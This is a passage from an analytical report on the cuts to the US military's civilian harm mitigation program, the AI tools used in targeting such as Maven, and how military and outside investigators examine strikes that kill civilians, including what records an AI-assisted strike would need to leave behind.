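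Instruction 3000.17 followed on 21 December 2023, making the program standing policy, assigning responsibilities to the commands and tying its own implementation to the action plan. A separate law, section 184 of title 10, requires the defense secretary to operate the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff, lends experts to commands and is supposed to store harm data and lessons. Neither law gives the staff a veto over strikes.

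### The inspector general's report

The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), published its evaluation of the plan on 13 May 2026 as report DOWIG-2026-084. It found real progress up to February 2025. The Pentagon had hired specialists, set up the Center and updated eight joint publications, including the one on targeting. Five of ten combatant commands had drafted their own policies. Joint Special Operations Command had developed training on cognitive bias and required it before deployment.

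The program had problems before the cuts, too. More than a dozen Pentagon components struggled to hire qualified people. The steering committee, chaired by senior officials, took until December 2024 to establish which offices were responsible for which actions. Only three of the ten commands showed that they had even partly included the civilian environment in their operational or contingency plans. Most commands had set up cells to assess harm, but few had practiced using them.

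One unfinished action in the plan, which bears directly on AI, was for the Joint Staff to standardize the words used for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff spread common terms through its doctrine, but the DoD Inspector General objected that doctrine is only advice and that nobody had set a common level of confidence for positively identifying a target. The Joint Staff replied that the action required only common terms. That may be a correct reading of the plan, but a commander who sees a model's score of 0.85 still has no common standard for deciding whether it is high enough to identify a target.

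In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating the Center or greatly reducing it. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and Instruction 3000.17. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center. Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals by April 2026, but much of the program had already stopped. The steering committee met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024 but not afterward. Specialists left or moved to other jobs, and one command had given up most of its harm mitigation work by March 2025.

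The Army also stopped paying for the shared database, which was due to enter use on 1 October 2025. The report's main text describes the database as on track for that date, but according to an appendix, users who tested it found it unusable, with serious problems in how it managed data. The main text may be referring to the schedule and the appendix to the product. The Pentagon lost the tool that was supposed to let the Center fulfill three of its nine legal purposes, and the Center began looking for a substitute among existing systems.

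The watchdog concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with Instruction 3000.17, a policy that federal law requires it to have and follow. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* overstates this as a finding that the Pentagon is violating the law. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, disputed the watchdog's conclusion, saying that the Pentagon had named the required official, that the Center still had full-time staff, and that no plan to ensure compliance was needed. The watchdog answered that the official must also oversee the policy and that the Center must perform particular tasks. The watchdog has the stronger argument, because an office with a few employees and no database can exist without doing most of what the law requires.

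### How many people remained

Published staff figures differ partly because they cover different groups. Defense One reports a little under 200 people in total before the cuts and about two dozen, some of them part-time, by the start of the Iran war. A later Pentagon memo equates 70 full-time staff with 35 percent of the program, which implies a total of 200 and is consistent with the higher figure.

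The original size of Central Command's team is uncertain. Defense One reports 16 people, but at a Senate hearing in May 2026 Admiral Cooper agreed with Senator Mark Kelly that the team had gone from ten to one. Kelly's office published the transcript in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*.

| Group | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
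| Whole program | A little under 200 | About 24, some part-time | Defense One |
| The Center | About 40, including contractors, in January 2025 | 9 by the end of September 2025 | Department of War |
| Central Command | 16, or 10 | 1 | Defense One for 16; Office of Senator Mark Kelly for 10 |

The team may have had 16 people in early 2025 and ten by the time most of the cuts came, but neither source explains the difference. The Center's own report puts its staff loss at "approximately two thirds", but a fall from 40 to 9 is 78 percent. The two-thirds figure might exclude contractors. If these figures are right, the Center and Central Command together had ten people, which left about 14 for all the other commands, the military services and the Pentagon's own offices.

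In an April 2026 letter, senators wrote that the commands had lost over 90 percent of their civilian harm staff to cuts, and that the Pentagon had closed the special operations office for civilian harm and removed specialists from strike teams (Office of Senator Luján, 2026). If this is accurate, the loss of those specialists could matter more than one would expect from the totals, because they were in a position to object before a strike.

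Central Command had told the Pentagon that it needed at least nine harm mitigation staff to function. At the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, 16 people working 12-hour shifts and doing nothing else could spend 34 minutes on each target. Nine people could spend 19 minutes on each, and one person about two. One person who spent an hour on each target folder could examine 12 a day, or 3.5 percent of the total.

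The shortage also limits what the Pentagon learns after strikes. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), Cooper said in May 2026 that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, and that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after 13,629 munitions had been used. The British monitoring group Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents of reported civilian casualties. Some of these reports may be wrong or may concern Israeli strikes, but the Pentagon can't determine which ones from a single investigation.

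After the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command and learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told the group to send the evidence to the Center, which had nine employees.

### AI tools for harm mitigation

The Center's remaining staff helped build a layer of civilian data for Maven, so that people working on targets, intelligence and civil affairs could see the same information about civilians on the map they already used. A defense official told The Intercept that this provided a "better layer of protection". It could help by showing an analyst that a clinic is beside a launcher while the analyst is still building the target folder. But a hurried user might not check whether a blank area on the map means that no civilians live there or that nobody has collected the data.

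The Center also developed an AI assistant by adding its own guidance on civilian harm to AskSage, an AI platform that the Army already had. The assistant is a prototype for analyzing data on the civilian environment. The Center's report doesn't describe it as deciding whether a strike harmed anyone, despite The Intercept's headline about "AI assessments". In an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, a pilot version connected to Maven helped civil affairs staff validate such data in 97 percent less time. Three Army corps then asked for access.

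The time saved is large enough that a team of nine could check a district it would otherwise skip. However, the Department of War gives no figures for accuracy. An assistant might confirm that a compound is a fuel depot by consulting the same old entry the target folder relied on, which would save time but leave the entry unchecked. Planting outdated entries in the next exercise would show whether this happens.

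A study that the Center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, recommends using AI to help analyze data on harm across many incidents at once. Commands may need to assess harm this way in a large war, when investigating each incident separately may be impossible. For example, they might estimate harm across a whole city from satellite images of damaged buildings. Such an estimate could show a commander that a campaign is killing more civilians than expected, but commands would still need records of individual strikes to find out whether a model had mistaken water trucks for fuel trucks.

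### Evidence that the work helps

Misidentification caused about half of the civilian harm incidents that Larry Lewis studied in Afghanistan. Even a perfect collateral damage estimate would have done little to prevent these incidents, because it counts the people around the target and assumes that the target itself is correct. This is a good reason to have staff who question whether the target has been identified correctly.

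Lewis's study doesn't establish how many mistakes harm mitigation staff prevent. It could cover only incidents that left a record, and the proportions may differ elsewhere. In Afghanistan, troops and aircrews often had to judge whether people without uniforms were hostile. In a campaign against buildings in Iran, old database entries may cause more mistakes than misread behavior does. That would probably make harm mitigation staff more useful, but nobody has published a comparable study of that war.

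The Pentagon also disagreed with a 2024 recommendation from congressional auditors that it set performance goals and measures for the action plan, which could have helped it measure the program's effect. No one has yet published a comparison of strikes that the staff reviewed with similar strikes that they didn't. A command could produce one by sending a random tenth of its deliberate targets to a red team and counting how often the team found an error that everyone else had missed.

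Civilian deaths since the staff cuts suggest, but don't prove, that the cuts increased civilian harm. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the official count of 153 for 2025 leaves out the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Defense One attributes all 153 deaths to the air campaign in Yemen, most of them to two strikes. Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilians killed there. But the campaign began in March 2025, when the cuts were still under way, and a more intense campaign would have endangered more civilians even with a full staff.

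That campaign shows why staff need to be in place early. The Center planned to send people to Central Command's harm assessment cell, but the campaign ended after 52 days, before anyone deployed. A current defense official told The Intercept that the Center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes. Wes Bryant, who led the Center's work on harm assessments until the Pentagon forced him out, said it could see little or nothing of operations. Bryant is an open critic of the cuts, though the official agreed with him. If they are right, hiring more people would achieve little unless commanders also let them see the targets.

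### The case for the cuts

Pentagon leaders have never published a full argument for the cuts. In a February 2025 proposal, the Army called the program redundant. Hegseth reportedly regarded it as "woke" and out of step with his emphasis on lethality, and he later promised senior officers "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". According to the Daily Herald, officials had orders from the first day of Trump's second term to submit plans for closing the Center.

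Cooper gave a more practical defense at the Senate hearing. He said that avoiding civilian casualties had become part of Central Command's culture, that "dozens, if not hundreds" of people took part in it, and that the nine who left the team were still at the command in other roles. He invited the senators to its headquarters in Tampa to see how targeting works. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that on 26 May he sent his forces a memo calling the protection of civilian life paramount.

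Targeting staff make far more decisions than a small advisory team could review, so their habits matter more on most days. A separate team might even encourage them to treat civilians as somebody else's problem. But people who build targets all day are poorly placed to question their own database, and few of them have time to call an aid group. When Kelly asked Admiral Cooper what extra steps he was taking, Cooper said his command had warned Iranians more than 100 times that their own side might use them as human shields. Such warnings may help people who live near a real military site, but they do little for people in a building that the database wrongly lists as military.

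Most senior commanders wanted to keep the program. In early 2025 Hegseth's office asked them to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small central office, and abolishing the program. Nine commands chose the 65 percent cut, the mildest option. The two commands responsible for nuclear and cyber operations rejected all three and asked to keep everything. Central Command wanted to retain all 16 of its staff and warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification and reduced battlespace awareness". According to the DoD Inspector General, Joint Staff and command officials also warned that misidentification wastes munitions.

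Commanders seldom volunteer to lose staff, so their answers are not neutral evidence. But they gave those answers to a new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who evidently didn't want to hear them, and they argued that the program made their strikes more accurate. Defense One reports that General Erik Kurilla, who then led Central Command, appealed to Hegseth to keep the program.

### The proposed restoration

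In April 2026, about six weeks after the Iran war began, Colby sent Hegseth a memo proposing to rebuild the program with 70 full-time staff, close to what nine commands had asked for a year earlier. Under the proposal, all the regional commands could have harm mitigation staff again, and the Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, where it could work more easily with the Navy and the Air Force. The proposal became public in August, when Defense One and WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) covered it. No decision appears to have become public since.

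Money is a minor obstacle. Officials estimated that the whole program cost about $80 million a year before the cuts, including $7 million for the Center. Finding qualified people may be harder, since the Pentagon struggled to do so even when it supported the program. The quickest way to start would be to bring back staff who moved to other military jobs, including the nine at Central Command.

Colby's memo mentions investigations into civilian harm, reports to Congress and payments to victims. These are necessary, but a staff of 70 could easily spend all its time on them, especially with hundreds of reported incidents in Iran still to examine. To reduce errors in future strikes, some of the staff would need to work on target folders and databases instead.

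### Dutch and other allied efforts

The Netherlands began its own reforms after a disaster that its government had kept from the public. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. Explosives stored there blew up and killed dozens of civilians. Dutch journalists revealed in 2019 that the Netherlands had carried out the strike. The target was correctly identified, so better computer vision wouldn't have helped. Someone who knew the neighborhood might have warned that families were living close to the factory. The standard method for estimating collateral damage doesn't model secondary explosions.

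The Dutch defense ministry has since reviewed its approach together with outside groups, in a project called the Roadmap Process. *Looking back to look forward*, which CIVIC wrote as part of a group with a Dutch peace organization and Utrecht University, ranks the Netherlands among the leaders in such reviews. It also says the American action plan and Instruction 3000.17 served as models for allies. British campaigners and researchers are trying to adapt this experience to larger wars. *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey, 2025) draws lessons for Britain's armed forces.

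Through regular contact with outside groups, the Dutch ministry gets criticism from people whose careers don't depend on the armed forces, which a commander's own staff can't easily provide. These groups don't see live target folders, so they can improve policy and records but can't stop a strike. There is much less public evidence about who inside a Dutch or British headquarters checks folders for civilian harm, how many such people there are, or whether they have examined any AI system. On paper, the American program went further than the Dutch or British ones, with specialists at the commands and a law that requires a central office.

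The allies compare their methods in an informal contact group that began in 2022. The Department of Defense's *Readout of International Contact Group Meeting on Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* lists ten countries that attended a meeting in September 2024: the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Norway. In September 2026 the group met at NATO headquarters, and Britain and the Netherlands helped organize the meeting. The topics included coalition operations, training exercises and joint reporting of harm, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO confronts rising risks to civilians as wartime infrastructure crises escalate* (2026). *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States, which had helped found the group, sent no delegation.

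This absence matters most for coalition strikes. Smaller air forces often use American intelligence and estimates of harm to strike targets that American staff have developed. A Dutch officer who doubts the description of a building may need someone at the US command to look into it, but the Central Command team that used to handle such questions now has one member.

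## Military investigations after a strike and the records they need

Investigators have weeks to study a target folder that a commander may have read in minutes, and they can often find out who was really in the building. But they depend on what somebody recorded. After a 2024 strike that killed a student in Iraq, the US military could not establish whether AI had helped choose the target.

### Three kinds of inquiry

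The US armed forces look into civilian harm in three ways. A civilian harm assessment is an administrative finding on whether an operation probably harmed civilians, and it doesn't decide guilt. A command investigation is an inquiry that a commander orders to establish the facts of an incident. A criminal investigation looks for evidence that somebody committed an offense. The Department of Defense's instruction on civilian harm mitigation, *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), explains how assessments work and when they should lead to one of the other inquiries. The table follows Army rules for command investigations; the other services have their own.

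| Inquiry | Who orders it | Standard of proof | What it can recommend | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian harm assessment | The combatant command, which must start one if it learns of possible civilian casualties | More likely than not | Lessons, changes in procedure, a fuller investigation | At the first review, if staff can't match the report to a US operation, or with the commander who approves the result |
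| Command investigation | A commander, who usually has a choice | The greater weight of the evidence | Discipline, changes in training or procedure, further inquiries | With the commander, who may not order one, or may reject its findings |
| Criminal investigation | Military criminal investigators, often after a report from a command | Credible information to begin, proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Investigators supply evidence; prosecutors or commanders decide on charges | When nobody reports a possible crime, or when the evidence is too weak to bring charges |

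To begin an assessment, staff try to match the date, time and place of reported harm to a US operation. Matching is difficult because survivors rarely know exact coordinates. In the war against the Islamic State, assessors searched only within 50 meters of a reported location, according to New York Times reporting cited by Airwars. If a family named the nearest mosque and their house was 120 meters from it, that search would miss the strike. A 200-meter radius would cover 16 times the area, but staff would have more unrelated strikes to rule out. When Airwars compared the figures, the US-led coalition had admitted 1,139 civilian deaths, while Airwars' most conservative estimate was 7,316. Instruction 3000.17 now requires search areas and time windows wide enough to include every US operation that might have caused the harm.

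The people who conduct an assessment must not have taken part in the strike. But they may work for the commander who oversaw it, and that commander or a delegate approves the result.

An officer running an Army command investigation can obtain Army records and question soldiers, but cannot force a contractor's employees to testify. The people best able to explain why a model gave a water truck a high score may work for the software company, and their cooperation is voluntary unless the company's contract requires it. If the evidence leads to someone more senior than the investigating officer, the officer must report this so that a higher-ranking investigator can take over. This could happen early in an AI case, because senior leaders usually choose the software and set the pace of strikes. After a legal review, the commander who ordered the investigation normally decides whether to accept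 its findings.

If staff find credible information during an assessment that a crime caused the harm, they must suspend the assessment, preserve the evidence and notify criminal investigators. Since December 2023, independent military prosecutors have decided whether to bring charges of murder or manslaughter. Commanders still decide whether to bring many lesser charges, such as dereliction of duty.

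### The international duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, such as willful killing, and to try them or hand them over to another state. Customary law also requires states to investigate other war crimes by their forces. States must suppress lesser violations too, such as careless verification of a target, which is hard to do without finding out what happened. The presentation "Geneva Academy's *Guidelines on Investigating in Armed Conflict*" (2019) describes the obligations as implicit and notes that the law lacks clear standards.

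The Geneva Academy, a Swiss research institute, began drafting its *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of IHL* (2019) in 2014 in response to large differences in how states investigate, and the Red Cross joined the project in 2017. The guidelines call for independent, impartial, thorough and prompt criminal investigations, and encourage forces to record their operations so that investigators can examine them later. *Investigating LOAC violations* (2019), a post on a military justice blog, notes that the guidelines are non-binding but cover lesser violations as well as war crimes. This broad coverage suits AI-assisted strikes, where investigators are more likely to find poor checking than an intention to kill civilians.

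European states also have duties under human rights law. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had failed to properly investigate the deaths of civilians whom its soldiers were accused of killing in Basra, Iraq.

According to the *DOD Law of War Manual* (2015), Pentagon policy has required a thorough investigation of every "reportable incident", meaning a possible violation of the law of armed conflict supported by credible information. For this requirement to take effect, someone must first recognize the incident as reportable. *DOD Law of War Policies*, a report by congressional auditors, found that Africa Command's policy still used outdated definitions of the term.

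### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The crew meant to attack a building about 400 meters away that the Taliban had seized. Central Command's investigation reconstructed the mistake. The crew had taken off without a full briefing or the no-strike list, which included the hospital. They moved away from the city to avoid a suspected missile, and from their new position the coordinates they had received led them to an open field. They then searched for a building that fit the description and chose the hospital. When the gunship returned to its original position, its targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

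Central Command concluded that some of those involved had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative punishments, and none faced criminal charges.

On 29 August 2021 a US drone crew in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing it was part of an Islamic State bomb plot, and destroyed it with a missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The Pentagon initially said it had stopped an attack, but The New York Times found that the strike had killed ten members of one family, seven of them children.

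The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes). People who expected a bomb had apparently mistaken water containers for explosives. The video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, though Said thought viewers could easily have missed this at the time. He found no violation of law and no crime. In December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

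Crootof sees confirmation bias in both strikes. To test for it, investigators need to know what people believed before they saw each piece of evidence. In an AI-assisted strike, an analyst might see the label "suspicious vehicle" before watching any video, or might already suspect the driver when the label appears. If the label came first, investigators could recommend hiding it until the analyst has written down an opinion. If the suspicion came first, it might help more to ask another analyst who hasn't heard the first one's view.

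### The New York Times files

Senior officers investigated the Kunduz and Kabul strikes under intense public attention, but most reports of civilian harm get much less. In December 2021 The New York Times published findings from more than 1,300 US assessment reports on the air war in Iraq and Syria, which it had obtained through freedom of information requests and lawsuits.

None of the reports recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. Assessors visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. They often rejected allegations because overhead video showed no bodies, although the footage could be very short and a camera in the air can't show people under a collapsed roof. The later Instruction 3000.17 should make such rejections harder to justify. If a hospital reports three deaths from a US strike and no stronger evidence points the other way,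 an assessor should accept that the strike probably harmed civilians, even without imagery.

The military's reports attributed only 4 percent of cases to misidentification. The newspaper found that misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents at the sites its reporters visited, and that those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries there. The sites were not a random sample, so the rate for the whole war may be different. Still, assessors who almost never spoke to witnesses would have struggled to discover that a strike had hit the wrong people.

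The files did preserve some of the reasoning behind strikes. Airwars describes a declassified assessment that lists a vehicle's speed as the reason for a strike on 11 May 2017. Central Command later admitted that the strike killed two civilians. An outsider can judge that reasoning, and might point out that civilians also drive fast in a war zone. They would have much less to examine if the file contained only a model's score, such as 0.81.

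### The Pentagon's count for 2025

The Pentagon's latest annual review counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured by US operations in 2025. Finley (2026), in *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year*, reports that all of them were victims of three strikes in April 2025. The deadliest, on the port of Ras Isa, killed 80 people. An official told The Intercept that an attack on a migrant detention center killed 68 (*Total Whitewash*, 2026). If both were among the three strikes, the remaining one killed five. The Pentagon had counted only two civilians killed and two injured for 2024, according to Dunya News' *US strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians, wounded 243 in 2025* (2026).

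Central Command based its findings on US intelligence, imagery and public reports. The Pentagon decided against condolence payments for the three strikes and gave no reason.

All 153 civilian deaths the Pentagon counted were in Yemen, so it counted none from its other operations, including the air campaign in Somalia. The boat strikes killed more than 120 people in 2025, but the government calls the victims "narcoterrorists", and the review counts none of them as civilians. More careful assessments would change this only if the assessors could also question who qualifies as a civilian.

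Independent counts for the same campaign in Yemen are higher than the Pentagon's. The Yemen Data Project recorded at least 238 civilians killed and 467 injured, and Airwars tracked 224 deaths. In August 2026, about 15 months after the campaign ended, the Pentagon was still reviewing another 15 attacks. If those attacks killed an average of six civilians each, they would account for the whole difference of 85 deaths between the Pentagon's count and the Yemen Data Project's. The Pentagon's count may therefore rise considerably, though probably slowly, since Central Command has only one person left on its civilian harm team.

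A new rule may also make official counts harder to compare with independent ones. The Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026) forbids Pentagon staff to publicly cite, as authoritative, figures from designated terrorist organizations, governments they control, or any source that relies on such figures. The Houthis, a designated organization, control the authorities in much of Yemen, including many of the hospitals that receive the wounded.

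The Houthis have an obvious reason to exaggerate, so caution about their totals makes sense. The rule covers public communications and doesn't stop assessors from using a hospital's list of names as a lead. But if no credible source is available, officials must say they cannot provide an assessment, even when they have good reason to think the number of deaths is well above zero.

### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

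Israel created its fact-finding assessment mechanism during the 2014 Gaza war. Officers from outside the chain of command involved in an incident gather information and pass it to the Military Advocate General, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. Formally, this is more independent than the American system, in which the commander of an operation may approve the findings about it, but it is less so when a case depends on legal advice that the Military Advocate General's own corps gave.

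After the 2014 war, the military said it had received about 500 complaints concerning some 360 incidents. By 2018, these had led to only one prosecution, of three soldiers for looting. The published summaries rarely contained enough evidence for outsiders to check how the other cases were handled. The low number of prosecutions doesn't prove that they were handled badly, since lawful attacks can also kill civilians.

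A military investigation can work quickly. In April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the aid group World Central Kitchen and killed seven workers. Within four days, the Israeli military published findings that officers had wrongly believed the cars carried Hamas gunmen. It dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders. The victims included citizens of several allied countries, which probably added to the urgency.

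Many other cases have produced no public result. Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, looked at 52 cases from October 2023 to June 2025 in which Israel had said it was investigating or would investigate. It found that 88 percent had ended without a finding of fault or remained unresolved. The group relied on English-language news reports, so it may have missed some outcomes. The mechanism's prominent published findings do not explain what Lavender or Gospel contributed to any strike.

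### What public evidence shows about AI records

The clearest American example of missing records is the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, described in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said computer vision had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence.

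When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a military spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of its use in the targeting process, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars considers the statements contradictory, but they could both be true if the files never recorded whether anyone used AI, because an investigator would then find no sign of it either way. Marijan calls al-Rawi the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. That goes further than the evidence, because the acknowledgment covered the night's strikes in general.

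Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to select targets. Instruction 3000.17 doesn't require them to. The minimum data that commands must keep includes the date, place, munition, target description, participating units, and whether the target was deliberate or dynamic. The list doesn't include software, though commands may add it. A separate provision directs commanders to archive strike data, as far as practicable, so that it can support later investigations.

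Maven probably logs a good deal. Palantir's documentation for its commercial products describes audit logs of what users do, and the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles call for AI systems with auditable methods and data sources. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI. Such a notice would have helped in al-Rawi's case, but an investigator couldn't learn from it alone which model was involved or what data it had used. No public document specifies which parts of a Maven recommendation the system saves, for how long, or whether harm assessors can see them. Israel has published even less about its systems.

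### One log, field by field

Suppose US forces struck the compound in the earlier example. The target folder listed it as a fuel depot, but an aid group was using it to store water. This invented log contains what an investigator would need.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data and dates | Database entry from 4 June 2025; drone video from 13 June 2026 | Was the information current? |
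| Model versions | Vehicle detector 4.2, in use since 10 June 2026; language model installed in May | Had anyone tested these versions, and which other strikes relied on them? |
| Settings | Targeting chief lowered the minimum score for display from 0.80 to 0.70 on 11 June | Would the detection have appeared before the change? |
| Output and score | "Military fuel vehicle", 0.74 | What did the software report? |
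| Alternatives | "Civilian tanker", 0.21, not displayed | Could the analyst have seen another possibility? |
| Edits | Analyst deleted "last confirmed June 2025" from the language model's summary | Did a person or the software leave out the warning? |
| Reviewer and time | Analyst 17 had the folder open for 4 minutes 10 seconds and did not open the video | Did the reviewer look at the original evidence? |
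| Approvals | Lawyer at 22:15 and commander at 22:40 on 19 June, both using version 3 of the folder | Who approved the strike, and what could they read at the time? |

Without this log, an investigator would find the old database entry and probably recommend updating it. From the log, investigators can see that a settings change also let the detection through, and that the screen did not display the label that turned out to be right. The analyst removed the date that would have warned the lawyer and the commander. Those two can't be blamed for ignoring a date they never saw, although either could have asked for one.

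The entry on settings would also help investigators review other targets. If the system displayed 40 detections with scores between 0.70 and 0.80 after 11 June, investigators could recheck them all, and the commander could postpone any strikes still pending. Investigators would also need records of rejected targets to find out whether analysts were more suspicious of these weaker detections.

Such records would be cheap to store. At 100 kilobytes of text per target, logs for 13,000 targets would take up 1.3 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Adding an hour of video per target, at five megabits per second, would take about 29 terabytes, or a few large hard drives. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because a log may reveal intelligence sources. Marijan wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that independent reviewers can use. An armed force would therefore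 have to decide in advance which reviewers may see the sensitive parts.

### Why rerunning the model may give another answer

An investigator might try to find out what the software recommended by rerunning it on the same data. But the vendor may have updated the model since the strike. If the new version labels the tankers as civilian, that doesn't establish what the analyst saw in June. Somebody may also have corrected the database entry, in which case the rerun would use better information than the original did. And if Palantir has removed Claude from Maven, investigators may no longer have access to the model that helped write folders for the Iran war.

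A language model may write something different when it is run again on the same data. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a summary involves 20 such choices, each independent and with a 95 percent chance of coming out the same way again, the chance of getting the whole summary again is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. Running the model 1,000 times would show how often it invents "multiple sources", which is useful for deciding whether to keep using it, but wouldn't establish what it wrote on 19 June.

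Engineers can make the model always choose the most likely word, but the same input may still produce different text. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different totals, and the order may depend on how many other requests a server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too.

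Investigators can reliably know what the analyst saw only if it was saved at the time. Keeping a copy of the model is still worthwhile because investigators can use it to test possible causes. They could remove the old database entry, run the language model many times and see whether it still describes the compound as a fuel depot. An image detector usually makes no random choices, so a saved copy should give nearly the same score for the same video.

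### What a log cannot show about the reviewer

The log shows that the analyst had the folder open for 4 minutes 10 seconds. The analyst may have read it carefully or spent most of that time on the phone. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can read a two-page folder in three seconds. If analysts learn that investigators look at these times, some will leave folders open for longer.

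Asking for a written reason helps only if people write a new one each time. Suppose an analyst entered "confirmed by imagery" for 300 targets, but the log shows they never opened the imagery for 280 of them. That is strong evidence that the analyst was skipping the check rather than making an occasional slip. Even if the analyst had opened every image, investigators couldn't tell from the log whether they had doubts or just looked for something that matched the label.

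Investigators can interview the analyst, preferably before the analyst learns who died, because knowing the outcome tends to change people's memories of how sure they were. They can also look at the analyst's past performance. If the unit had tested its analysts with deliberately flawed folders, the share this analyst caught would be better evidence of careful reading than the time on the log.

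## Investigators outside the chain of command

Outside investigators don't need a commander to approve their findings, so they are more independent than officers running a command investigation. But most of them aren't allowed to read analysts' logs, and many have to start with the strike site and the people killed instead of the target folder.

Outsiders can often use names, photographs and hospital records to prove that civilians died, and sometimes whose bomb killed them. Proving why a force chose the target usually requires classified records. If a strike hit a compound listed in the target folder as a fuel depot, a reporter could photograph the burst water tanks and interview survivors. That evidence wouldn't show whether the strike resulted from an old database entry, a model that mislabeled a tanker, or a false tip that an enemy commander was sleeping there.

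| Investigator | Access | What it can compel | What it can establish about an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Their own department's staff and records, including secret ones | Records; in the Pentagon's case, also testimony from contractors | Model version, data and reviewers' actions, if the system saved them |
| Legislatures | Briefings and whatever files the government hands over | Testimony and documents, if the majority votes for a subpoena | How forces use a system in general, and sometimes its part in one strike |
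| Courts | Evidence from the parties, sometimes in secret | Disclosure, unless immunity or secrecy rules prevent it | Whether a state can justify a strike; rarely how a model worked |
| Commissions of inquiry | Whatever their mandate allows, often including secret files | Depends on national law | Much the same as an inspector general, for their own state's systems |
| UN missions | Survivors, public material, and the site if the state lets them in | Nothing | Whether officials or insiders have described AI use |
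| Journalists and groups such as Airwars | Survivors, public material, leaks | Nothing, though they can sue for documents | The same, and patterns across many strikes |

### How outsiders count the dead and look for causes

Airwars counts deaths by name. To identify those killed at the school in Minab, Airwars (2026) went through dozens of sources, reconstructed family trees and linked children to parents who also died. In April an Iranian prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, down from the 168 officials had reported earlier. Airwars includes a name from a government official in its minimum death count only if an independent source also reports it. At first it could match 152 of the 156 names. It kept the other four on its list but left them out of the minimum, which had risen to 157 by October as more sources appeared.

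Outside investigators can establish who died, but they learn almost nothing about the target folder. Airwars can get closer to the causes by comparing strikes. If 30 wrongly struck buildings had all changed use in the past five years, old data would be a likely explanation. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether a person or a model had relied on it.

Journalists can sometimes reconstruct what a drone crew misread. After the 2021 Kabul strike, The New York Times obtained security camera video from the office of the aid group where Zemari Ahmadi worked, which showed him and a colleague filling containers with water. The newspaper published its findings within two weeks, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake a week later. The video showed only what Ahmadi was doing, so the crew's reasons for following him had to come from the military.

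Reporters depend mostly on insiders to learn how an AI system works. The public knows about the 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets because an officer described them, and outsiders can't check his account against the logs. Such information can also take years to become public. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a book by the journalist Katrina Manson revealed in March 2026 that US forces had used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Outsiders also have to avoid assuming that every automated tool uses AI. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that only some of the automated tools it documented in Gaza do.

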